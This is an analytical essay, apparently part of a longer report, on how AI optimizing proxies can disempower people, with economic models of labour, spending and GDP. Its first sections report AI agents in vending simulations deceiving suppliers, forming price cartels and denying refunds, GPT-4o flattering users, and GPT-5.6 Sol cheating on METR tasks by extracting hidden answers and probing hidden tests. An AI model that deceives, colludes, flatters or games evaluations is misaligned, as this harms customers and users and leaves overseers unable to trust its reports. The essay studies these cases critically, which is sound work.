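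Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, turned its $500 into an average of just over $8,000. Some of its methods resembled fraud. According to a summary on the website Claude World, it told a supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had also ordered from other suppliers. The supplier then cut its price by 40 percent. The agent also cited rival quotes that did not exist, and its end-of-year review listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes. In the Arena, it recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing cartel.

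Later models varied in their tactics. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in April that his company's GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 had lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in the comparison, but he was citing Andon Labs' results. If he described them correctly, winning did not require deception.

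Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that the next Claude model still joined price cartels, though less often, and that the company found no deception by it. Opus 4.8 also earned less than its predecessors. This could mean that honesty reduces earnings, in which case a business that picks the agent that earns the most will tend to end up with a dishonest one, even if it never asked for that. But Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, another Andon Labs benchmark, so some of the drop may be unrelated to honesty.

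The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a newer Anthropic model that told a supplier about a nonexistent cheaper distributor. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so it could dictate his prices. Against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price collusion. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

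In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182. The Japanese technology site TechFeed attributes this balance to the five runs without competitors, though some reports attribute it to the Arena. In the Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, third with about $3,200. Five days before these reports, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* lists cases where the agent invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals, and ignored complaints when it should have paid refunds. A model can have a low average rate of deception and still deceive people when profit is its only goal.

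This misconduct hurt different groups. Withheld refunds and price-fixing hurt customers, and invented bids hurt suppliers. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. That broke a promise, but customers paid less as a result. A count of lies and broken deals is therefore a poor measure of how well the business served its customers.

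The test's instructions encouraged ruthless play but probably don't fully explain it, since GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 behaved differently in much the same test. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the agent was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximize its balance, and that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. Bluffing at poker doesn't make a person dishonest, and a model that recognizes a game might likewise behave better in a real shop. But real owners also give blunt orders to make money, and a trustworthy agent should know that such an order doesn't license fraud.

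The evidence is still limited. Andon Labs ran each model only a few times, and most accounts of deception describe selected episodes rather than how often it occurred. The agents also got their goal from instructions. Nobody had trained them on the bank balance as El and Zou trained theirs on audience choices, so the simulations provide little evidence about the effects of such training.

### Approval from real users

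Developers train AI systems on approval. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

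OpenAI trains its models by scoring their responses on several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish a test separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

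The review before the launch relied partly on the same proxy. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage. The results were good, but such a test can't reveal a fault that users enjoy. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

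OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognized the problem by Sunday, changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. It could act this quickly because the fault was obvious and the old model was still available. Afterwards, the company promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user tests looked good. It admitted in its first explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

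In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI assistant to write her comment on a development plan, then submit a text that misstates her position.

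A transcript seldom reveals what a user really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using Claude models to classify the conversations. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential for false beliefs, as when the assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of disempowerment was rarer, but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

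Evidence of actual harm was less common. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 percent, they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the assistant had written, which they immediately regretted. These are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to mention it.

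Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values or accepted judgments that were not their own.

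This difference matters for anyone who uses approval to train an AI system, because users who mark down advice they regret can't do the same for a false belief they still hold. But part of the difference comes from how the researchers identified harmful actions. They often relied on expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid answer. Some may sincerely have wanted to hand over a decision.

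Sharma and colleagues also tested more directly what training on preferences rewards. They wrote 360 prompts intended to elicit disempowering answers and collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, then selected the highest-scoring answer from sets of different sizes. Larger sets mean more optimization pressure, so if the preference model had learned to reward disempowerment, the share of disempowering answers would have risen as the sets grew. It hardly changed. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may be why its scores did not show the bias found in the raw ratings. But selecting answers with this model did not make disempowering answers less common either. The prompts were artificial, and the AI system that graded the answers was inconsistent,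 so the test could have missed a small effect.

### Cheating on the test itself

Tests of what AI systems can do are also proxies. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

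In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

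METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

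The spread arises because passing a test normally means that the model did the work, but a model that cheats can pass without doing it. No scoring rule fully fixes this. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could have done honestly, and counting it as success rewards a different skill. METR also notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol. R&D World reports that OpenAI's own documentation for the model acknowledges "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", so the behavior was not confined to METR's tests.

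METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was so obvious. OpenAI had monitored the model's internal use and shared incidents with METR. It had also avoided training the model on its written reasoning, because doing so might have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR argues that if these practices exposed cheating, they would probably expose more dangerous tendencies too. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

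METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. The same doubt applies to Opus 4.8's results in the vending simulation. Andon Labs found no deception, but an earlier Claude model had recognized that the business was not real, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere.

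## What happens when institutions no longer need people

An institution can stop serving people without any of the lying or cheating that those tests uncovered. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that it may be enough for machines to become better or cheaper than people at the work institutions need. Their paper gives the most detailed version of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis.

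Kulveit and colleagues begin with the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, in the sense that they mostly produce what people want, whether or not they are just. They argue that people control these systems explicitly when they vote, choose what to buy, boycott companies and go on strike. People also influence them implicitly, because institutions run on human work and thought and so have to keep people alive, able and reasonably willing. They think this implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it, which also makes its importance hard to measure.

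If machines replace people, both kinds of influence weaken. An employer that can run its factory without people doesn't need to attract workers or fear a strike. A boycott also matters less if the people boycotting account for little of its sales. Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to work and spending, to making and spreading culture, and to taxes, armies and courts. They separately claim that AI systems will pursue harmful rewards more effectively wherever institutions already offer them. This proxy failure would add to the damage, but it isn't a premise of the argument about dependence.

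The paper's executive summary states the argument more strongly. It attributes the stability of this arrangement "only" to the necessity of human participation, which leaves little role for votes, law or affection. The weaker claim that institutions' dependence on people is one of several sources of stability is easier to defend.

### A small model of spending on people

Suppose an institution spends w on people, in wages, training and decent conditions. They contribute 2√w units of work, so each extra unit of spending adds less work than the one before. Each unit of work earns the institution p, so its net gain is 2p√w − w. One more unit of spending brings in about p/√w. The institution therefore keeps spending until p/√w falls to 1, at w = p².

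The table shows the result for three values of p, first without any law and then with a law that requires the institution to spend at least 25 on people.

| Value of a unit of work (p) | Spending on people | Net gain | Spending with the law | Net gain with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 | −15 |

The institution pursues the same goal with the same skill in every row. Spending falls from 100 to 1 only because people's work has become less valuable to it, perhaps because a machine now does it for less.

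The value of people's work doesn't have to fall steadily. AI tools might make people more productive at first, which would raise p and spending with it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how wages could grow for a while and then collapse before machines can do everything. Rising pay in the early years is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis, which will be hard to test until late. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) questions whether the value of human work would collapse at all, since people might keep an advantage in some jobs or find well-paid work that AI systems are too busy to do.

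The legal minimum has no effect while p is 5 or more. When p is 1, it benefits people greatly by keeping spending at 25 instead of 1. But the institution now loses 15 instead of gaining 1, so escaping the law by lobbying, relocating or hiding what it does would be worth 16 to it. In general, escape is worth (5 − p)² once p is below 5, so the incentive to escape grows as people come to rely more on the law. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

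What triggers the obligation also matters. Suppose the law applies only to institutions that employ people, as a minimum wage does. An institution that spends 25 gets 10p back, so it makes a loss on people once p drops below 2.5. It can then avoid the loss by employing nobody and spending nothing, which leaves people worse off than with no law at all. Kulveit and colleagues observe that human labor already comes with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. Rules that protect workers can therefore speed up their replacement. An institution can't escape a duty by employing nobody if the duty applies regardless, as with a tax that pays for a public income, but it still has a reason to lobby against it.

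### What competition adds

A generous owner could ignore the model and keep spending 25. Suppose two companies each earn 30 from machines, and human work is worth 1 per unit to both. The one that spends 25 on people has 15 left to invest, while its rival, which spends 1, has 31. After several years, the rival will probably be much larger. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same competitive pressure to affect decisions as well as jobs. If AI systems choose suppliers and investments faster and better than managers do, a company that insists on human approval falls behind. They add that a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Once people expect machines to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train for it, which makes it more likely that machines will replace them.

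Kulveit and colleagues also apply this to countries. They cite MacInnes and colleagues, who argued in a 2024 paper that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

Competition limits what one company can do alone, but a legislature can set the same rule for every company under its law. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, grants that a concentration of power could be the "default path" but argues that people, institutions and legislators can still choose how to trade efficiency against safety and individual autonomy. In the example, a law that made both companies spend 25 would leave each with 15, while a foreign company outside the law would still have 31. The competition premise is therefore weaker when a rule can reach more of the rivals. It is weakest for local services such as care homes and schools, and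 strongest for armies and for goods that anyone can ship or download.

### When institutions need people and coerce them

Slavery and serfdom are objections to the claim that people are protected when others depend on them. American planters depended on enslaved people to grow cotton, and Russian landowners depended on serfs to farm their estates, so both groups prevented those people from leaving.

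A landlord's need for labor can make it profitable to hold workers by force. For example, a worker might produce 100 for a landlord and be able to earn 40 elsewhere. If the worker is free to leave, the landlord must pay 40 and keeps 60. If the landlord instead spends 15 on guards and 10 on the worker's bare subsistence, he keeps 75. If the worker produced only 20, the landlord would lose money either way and would let the worker go.

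Kulveit and colleagues accept that states and economies which relied on people have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They argue that this reliance still set an outer limit, because it left people some influence and because systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A slaveholder had to keep his workers alive, and his guards could refuse an order or change sides. This is a fair reply to the charge that dependence does nothing, but people can suffer greatly before a system collapses. Slavery lasted for centuries, and this limit did not protect people who were enslaved all their lives.

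Being needed protects people well only when they can refuse. An engineer whom several companies want to hire can turn down a bad offer. Serfs were also needed, but they could not refuse their lords' terms. If AI leaves an institution with no use for human labor, it also has no reason to force anyone to work, so the old motive for slavery would disappear. The danger would instead be neglect, or eviction if people occupied land or used energy that the institution wanted for something else. Automated guards would make eviction easier, because human guards might refuse to carry it out.

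### When institutions serve people who don't work

The opposite objection is that retired people in many rich countries do well although few employers need them. They live on pensions and savings, own homes and vote in large numbers. Children and people too ill to work also receive a great deal, much of it from relatives who love them. If institutions served people only for their work, all of these groups should be worse off than they are.

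Goldstein and Salib, who defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, describe two kinds of leverage that people can have without a job. One comes from voting. According to selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed to explain what keeps leaders in office, a leader has to satisfy a winning coalition. Under majority rule, that coalition is just over half the voters, and retired voters count toward it as much as working ones. Private favors for so many people would cost too much, so the leader's cheapest course is to provide public goods that everyone can enjoy.

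The other is the threat of revolt, according to a theory by Acemoglu and Robinson. A rich elite that fears a revolution can promise to share its wealth, but poor people know it could break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable, because the vote is hard to take back and still works in years when nobody is close to revolting.

This leverage gives an institution a second reason to spend on people. Suppose that spending w also produces 2√w units of goodwill, each worth v to the institution in votes or avoided unrest. The institution then spends (p + v)². If v is 5, spending falls from 225 to 36 as p falls from 10 to 1, but it never drops below 25, even if people's work becomes worthless. This floor equals the legal minimum, but the institution has no incentive to evade it, because spending 25 now gives it the largest net gain.

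The outcome depends mainly on whether v would fall with p. Kulveit and colleagues expect that it would, because a government that doesn't need its citizens loses less by taking away their rights. If v were always half of p, for instance, spending would be 2.25p², which approaches zero as p does.

Retirement is good evidence against the strong claim in the executive summary, since retired people are protected even though their work is no longer needed. It is much weaker evidence about a whole population that nobody needs, because today's pensioners live in societies that still depend on people. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one or have parents who do. A government that wanted to cancel elections and cut pensions would need help from officials, judges and soldiers, most of whom have families and pensions of their own. If everyone retired at once and machines took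 over those jobs, both protections would disappear together.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that the threat of revolt will necessarily fade. New technology might give ordinary citizens access to powerful weapons, and AI systems guarding a government might have their own goals and come into conflict with it. Neither possibility is very reassuring, because an income that depends on citizens' ability to cause a catastrophe is precarious, and AI guards that demanded a share of the wealth would demand it for themselves. The argument from voting is stronger. Courts, parties and the habit of accepting election results don't disappear when wages fall, so countries that already have them could keep v high for a long time. People would have much less protection where elections don't decide who governs.

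### Leverage in the worst case

Economic reasoning tends to overlook how precarious it is to be comfortable without having control. Ngo (2026) explains why in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*. He defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others act as adversaries. He argues that economists usually ask what is rational at the margin, but political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. For example, if a tyrant occasionally executes someone who seems disloyal, his other subjects may start punishing dissidents themselves to prove their loyalty, so even rare executions affect how everyone behaves every day.

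Ngo's main examples concern land taxes, free trade, universities and prediction markets. In the case of free trade, the United States moved much of its manufacturing abroad because that was efficient. He argues that most of its military supply chains now depend on production in China, a geopolitical rival, a dependence that would cause harm only in a conflict.

His distinction reveals a weakness in the spending model, where p is the value of one more unit of work. An airport may gain little from one more air traffic controller, but it has to close if all of them leave. People could therefore keep more influence than their wages suggest, as long as they hold some posts that machines can't take over at short notice. They might also receive generous payments while holding no such posts, and nothing in their daily lives would show how exposed they were.

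This supports a more precise version of the claim that dependence protects people. They are protected when their refusal to work, pay taxes or vote for the government again would hurt the institutions that depend on them. One commenter on the post replied that economists can already analyze threats and commitments by studying repeated games. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the vote is an example of such analysis. Another commenter, defending land taxes, blamed their unpopularity on retirees, who own a lot of land and "hold disproportionate political power", but gave no figures. If the commenter is right, retirees pass Ngo's test for now, since they could probably defeat a government that set out to impoverish them.

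### Resistance and differences between countries

People who see their position weakening may fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. He makes the same criticism of a scenario by Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both treat people as onlookers, when in fact people interpret what is happening to them, organize, and change how a technology spreads. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI.

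Jedlička suggests that people whose jobs depend on AI companies, or who have grown attached to AI companions, might defend the technology against those who had lost work or felt that machines were controlling them. The conflict could begin before very advanced AI exists. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of such AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. A forecast of disempowerment might therefore help prevent it.

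He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger traditions of labor protection and social insurance than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. He therefore thinks it unlikely that a uniform rollout will end in "global and permanent" disempowerment.

These criticisms mainly weaken the idea that competition will push every society smoothly in the same direction. They have less force against the claim about dependence, which some of Jedlička's own examples rely on. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and by his own account the machine breakers often had little lasting direct effect. Resistance should therefore have its best chance while human work is still valuable, and Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than weavers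 were. The charge that Kulveit and colleagues leave no room for action is also somewhat unfair, since they believe intervention is still possible and propose mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and international coordination.

Differences between countries also help less than they appear to. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries with the most disempowered populations may end up with the most powerful economies. The arms race between the United States and China, which Jedlička cites as a source of divergence, would add to the pressure to keep those benefits. And a ruling party's tight control of AI doesn't give its citizens any control.

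Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order. His argument is therefore mainly about whether the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily disempower people, and that permanent disempowerment requires people both to lose effective influence and to have no realistic way of ever restoring it. A country that let AI systems run its hospitals and tax offices would meet neither condition if its citizens could still vote to change the arrangement and somebody knew how to carry out the change.

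*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one way such knowledge could disappear. Institutions come to see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they no longer use, until they can't challenge the decisions even though they still have the vote and formal authority. None of these steps is inevitable. Airlines have pilots practice flying by hand although the autopilot does most of the flying, and a tax office could likewise keep trained staff who handle a share of cases without AI. But this practice would cost money every year and earn nothing in most years, so an institution facing heavy competition would probably cut it unless a law forced its rivals to pay for it too.

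## Output and spending when machines do the work

Companies depend on people both as workers and as customers. By spending their wages, people decide much of what companies produce. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of them acting out of self-interest, together reliably supply coffee to anyone who can pay for it. Most customers can pay because they do useful work themselves.

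### Why output has tracked welfare

Someone who spends $4 of her own money on a coffee presumably values it at $4 or more. If the café used $3 worth of beans, rent and labor to make it, the $1 of profit suggests that she valued the coffee more than other people valued those inputs. GDP adds up what people and institutions buy for final use, so it tends to rise when people get more of what they are willing to pay for.

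This reasoning holds only if customers know what they are buying, have alternatives, and spend the money on their own purposes. It also gives more weight to people with more money, since one yacht can add more to GDP than a year of groceries for a hundred poor families. Still, as long as ordinary people did most of the work and most of the buying, companies could not raise output for long without supplying things that ordinary people wanted.

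Consumers still do most of the spending in the American economy. *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), an indicators page from Ball State University's Center for Business and Economic Research, puts consumer spending in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of $21.4 trillion, or 68 percent of the $31.4 trillion economy. Later data in FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026) lower the spending figure by about 0.4 percent.

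The labor share, the part of income that goes to people for their work, fell from 65 percent of output in the early 1950s (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026) to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues say the labor share stayed near 60 percent of GDP for more than a century, but they use a different series. The bureau's figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of GDP, and leaves out government and nonprofit institutions.

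### How the circuit could break

Suppose an economy has no government or foreign trade. Workers earn 60 and spend all of it. Owners receive profits of 40, spend 20 on themselves and invest 20 in buildings and machines. Sales total 100. Then machines take over half of the work, and wages fall to 30.

If the owners keep spending and investing 40, total sales fall to 70. Profits stay at 40, because companies sell 30 less but also pay 30 less in wages. To keep sales at 100, the owners have to spend and invest 70, which raises their profits to 70. Lower wages therefore cause a slump if nobody replaces the workers' spending, but if somebody does, output can hold steady or grow while workers get less of it.

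The new buyers want different things. An owner who receives an extra 30 won't spend it all on bread, so some bakeries close and some builders of yachts or data centers expand. At this stage people still make the choices, though fewer of them do. Later, owners, companies and households may leave purchases to AI agents. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may even effectively own themselves, in which case their spending wouldn't be meant to serve any human owner.

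Wages could fall before or after AI agents take over people's purchases. A household could let an agent do its shopping while its income stays the same, and a society could have low wages while people still make every purchase themselves. The order affects who can object. A well-paid customer who dislikes her agent's choices can take her money elsewhere, but someone without an income can't object this way because they have no purchases to delegate.

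### AI agents as shoppers

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested how AI agents choose between products. In one setup, the agent received a list of products with their attributes and picked one for a person who had named a type of product but no particular requirements. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from eighth place on the list to first raised the product's share of selections from 4.1 percent to about 29 percent. Position affected choices both when agents received a list and when they looked at pictures of a web page, so the effect does not come only from misreading a screen. Which positions helped, and how much, depended on the model.

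The experiment also randomly attached badges to products. Agents were less likely to choose a product marked as an advertisement and more likely to choose one the platform endorsed. Favoring endorsed products is sensible if the endorsements are honest, but it gives the platform an opportunity to sell endorsements.

The sevenfold increase may not leave customers worse off. If the products are all about equally good, the agent's choice hardly matters, and people favor the top of a list too. The effect on sellers is clearer. Suppose agents make 1,000 purchases a day in some category and a seller earns $5 on each sale. Moving from eighth place to first would raise its daily sales from 41 to 287, earning it an extra $1,230 a day. The seller could spend up to that much to get the better position, and might find this cheaper than making a better product. Because many households may use the same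 model, one exploitable bias could redirect all of their spending at once.

An agent that accepts the first offer to meet its requirements rewards sellers for replying quickly. If it accepts an offer of $50 and a rival would have offered the same item for $40 ten seconds later, the customer overpays by $10 and will probably never find out. A seller who knows the agent buys this way has little reason to bid below $50.

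A purchase that an AI chose on a person's behalf would still count as consumer spending. National accounts record who paid and for what, but not who chose, so the consumer share of GDP could stay at 68 percent while people made fewer of the decisions behind it.

### What GDP would record

GDP leaves out most sales between companies. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for 20, the miller sells flour to a baker for 50, and the baker sells bread to households for 100. The three sales add up to 170, but GDP rises by only 100, because the price of the bread already includes the wheat and the flour. Adding up each business's sales minus its purchased inputs gives the same 100, with 20 from the farmer, 30 from the miller and 50 from the baker.

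The same rule applies to AI companies. If one sells market forecasts to another for 1,000 and buys software design from it for 1,000, and both use up what they buy as inputs, the two sales add nothing to GDP. Even a vast trade between machines could add almost nothing to GDP unless it ended in a sale to a final buyer. Companies count as final buyers when they invest, so a machine-directed economy would show up mainly as investment in data centers, chips, power plants, software and research. Some of it could also appear as exports or government purchases.

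When an American company buys a $100 chip from abroad, investment rises by $100 and net exports fall by $100, so American GDP does not change. An AI boom that relies on imported chips therefore adds less to GDP than it adds to investment.

Investment also weakens the connection between profit and welfare. Suppose a chip maker sells chips for 100 that cost it 40 to make. It reports a profit of 60 at once, while the buyer treats the chips as an asset and spreads their cost over several years. Total profits rise before the chips have produced anything for households, and whether they ever do depends on how the buyer uses them. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), American corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in that quarter, up from a rise of $74.4 billion in the first. The bureau has since revised its data,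 and the total does not show how much of the increase came from AI.

### Ghost GDP

In February 2026, an essay titled "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" imagined a financial crash caused by AI replacing workers. It was written by James Van Geelen, who founded the analysis firm Citrini Research, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah (Brady, 2026). The essay takes the form of a memo from June 2028, when AI has hollowed out office employment, American unemployment has reached 10 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its peak (Capital Brief). It calls the central problem "ghost GDP", which Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) explains as output that appears in the national accounts but does not circulate through the people who used to earn it. The essay helped set off a fall in American shares on February 23, when IBM lost about 13 percent.

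Critics responded within days. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the trading firm Citadel Securities argued the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. Hybrid Horizons wrote that the ghost "wasn't there".

The accounts support part of this criticism. Every sale is income for somebody, so GDP should come to the same total whether statisticians add up spending or income. In practice, the two totals differ only because of errors and gaps in the data. In the August estimates for the second quarter of 2026, real GDP grew at a rate of 1.5 percent and the income measure at 2.2 percent. All output in the accounts is either bought or added to inventories, which counts as investment. Companies don't keep making goods they can't sell, so if households stopped buying and nobody replaced them, measured GDP would fall.

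GDP can still grow without the gains going to the people who used to earn it. In the broken-circuit example, output stayed at 100 after wages halved, provided that owners spent and invested 70. Calling that output "ghost" is misleading because the goods are real and somebody wants them, but they go to different people or into machines.

The crash and the lasting loss of influence therefore depend on opposite assumptions about whether other spending replaces that of households. If nothing replaces it, a crash follows, but companies still need customers, so owners and governments have a selfish reason to put money back into people's hands. If investment and machine purchases fully replace it, share prices need not fall and nobody in business has that reason. People who worry about gradual disempowerment should find the second case more troubling.

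### A two-part economy

As an illustration, suppose people direct 70 units of spending and machines direct 30. Human-directed spending grows by 2 percent a year and machine-directed spending by 20 percent, with prices constant.

| Year | Human-directed spending | Machine-directed spending | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 5 | 77 | 75 | 51% |
| 10 | 85 | 186 | 31% |
| 20 | 104 | 1,150 | 8% |

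The whole economy grows by an average of 13.5 percent a year, far faster than any large country sustains today. People buy almost 50 percent more than they did at the start, but the share of the economy they direct has fallen from more than half to a twelfth. This is relative disempowerment, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that prosperity could hide it. They imagine that nearly all activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as building computing infrastructure for calculations that no human understands or cares about. They would count this as an enormous loss even if nobody became poorer, because people could no longer direct most resources toward their own ends.

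A reader who cares only about living standards could accept that outcome. The more serious threat to living standards is competition for things that both people and machines need. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose such scarce inputs make up 30 percent of what people buy, and their price rises eightfold while other prices stay the same. The same purchases now cost 0.7 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.1 times as much. Human spending of 104 therefore buys only what about 34 bought at the start, less than half of the original 70.

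People would adapt by using less of what had become expensive. If they kept 30 percent of their budget for scarce inputs instead of buying the old quantities, their real spending would be about 56, still a loss. With the fixed basket, a price rise of about 2.6 times is enough to cancel twenty years of growth. Cheap AI services, such as the entertainment in virtual worlds that Kulveit and colleagues think could become abundant, would not prevent a loss. Even if everything outside the scarce 30 percent were free, the old basket would cost 2.4 times as much as before, and real spending would be only 43.

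The fall from 70 to 34 is an average, so we can't tell from it who can still meet their basic needs. After a fall of that size, a household that used to spend four times the cost of its necessities could still buy them, but one that used to spend one and a half times their cost could not, and would reach absolute disempowerment even as the economy boomed. Kulveit and colleagues add that markets might stop supplying some resource-intensive goods if human customers became too small a part of demand. A drug or a water system with high fixed costs could then disappear even though some people could still pay the old price.

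The eightfold rise is the weakest assumption. High energy prices encourage companies to build more power plants, and AI could make building them cheaper, but the supply of land is harder to expand. The example also leaves out the people who receive the higher prices. A family that owns its home and some farmland could gain more from that property than it loses by paying higher prices, while a family that rents would only lose.

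### What growth models predict about wages

In the two-part economy, human spending grows by assumption. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, derives what would happen to wages if AI could do all economically valuable work. He calls a type of work a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Food and energy production are likely examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed, which may be true of crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics.

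Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of computing power, or compute, can eventually do each kind of work, and that compute grows without limit. The economy then automates every bottleneck. If only people could do the work at one bottleneck, the fixed number of workers would hold up everything else, so it would become worthwhile to use compute there too. Once the bottlenecks are automated, and if all work is a bottleneck, output equals A(Q + H), where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute needed to replace all human work, and A is what a unit of compute produces.

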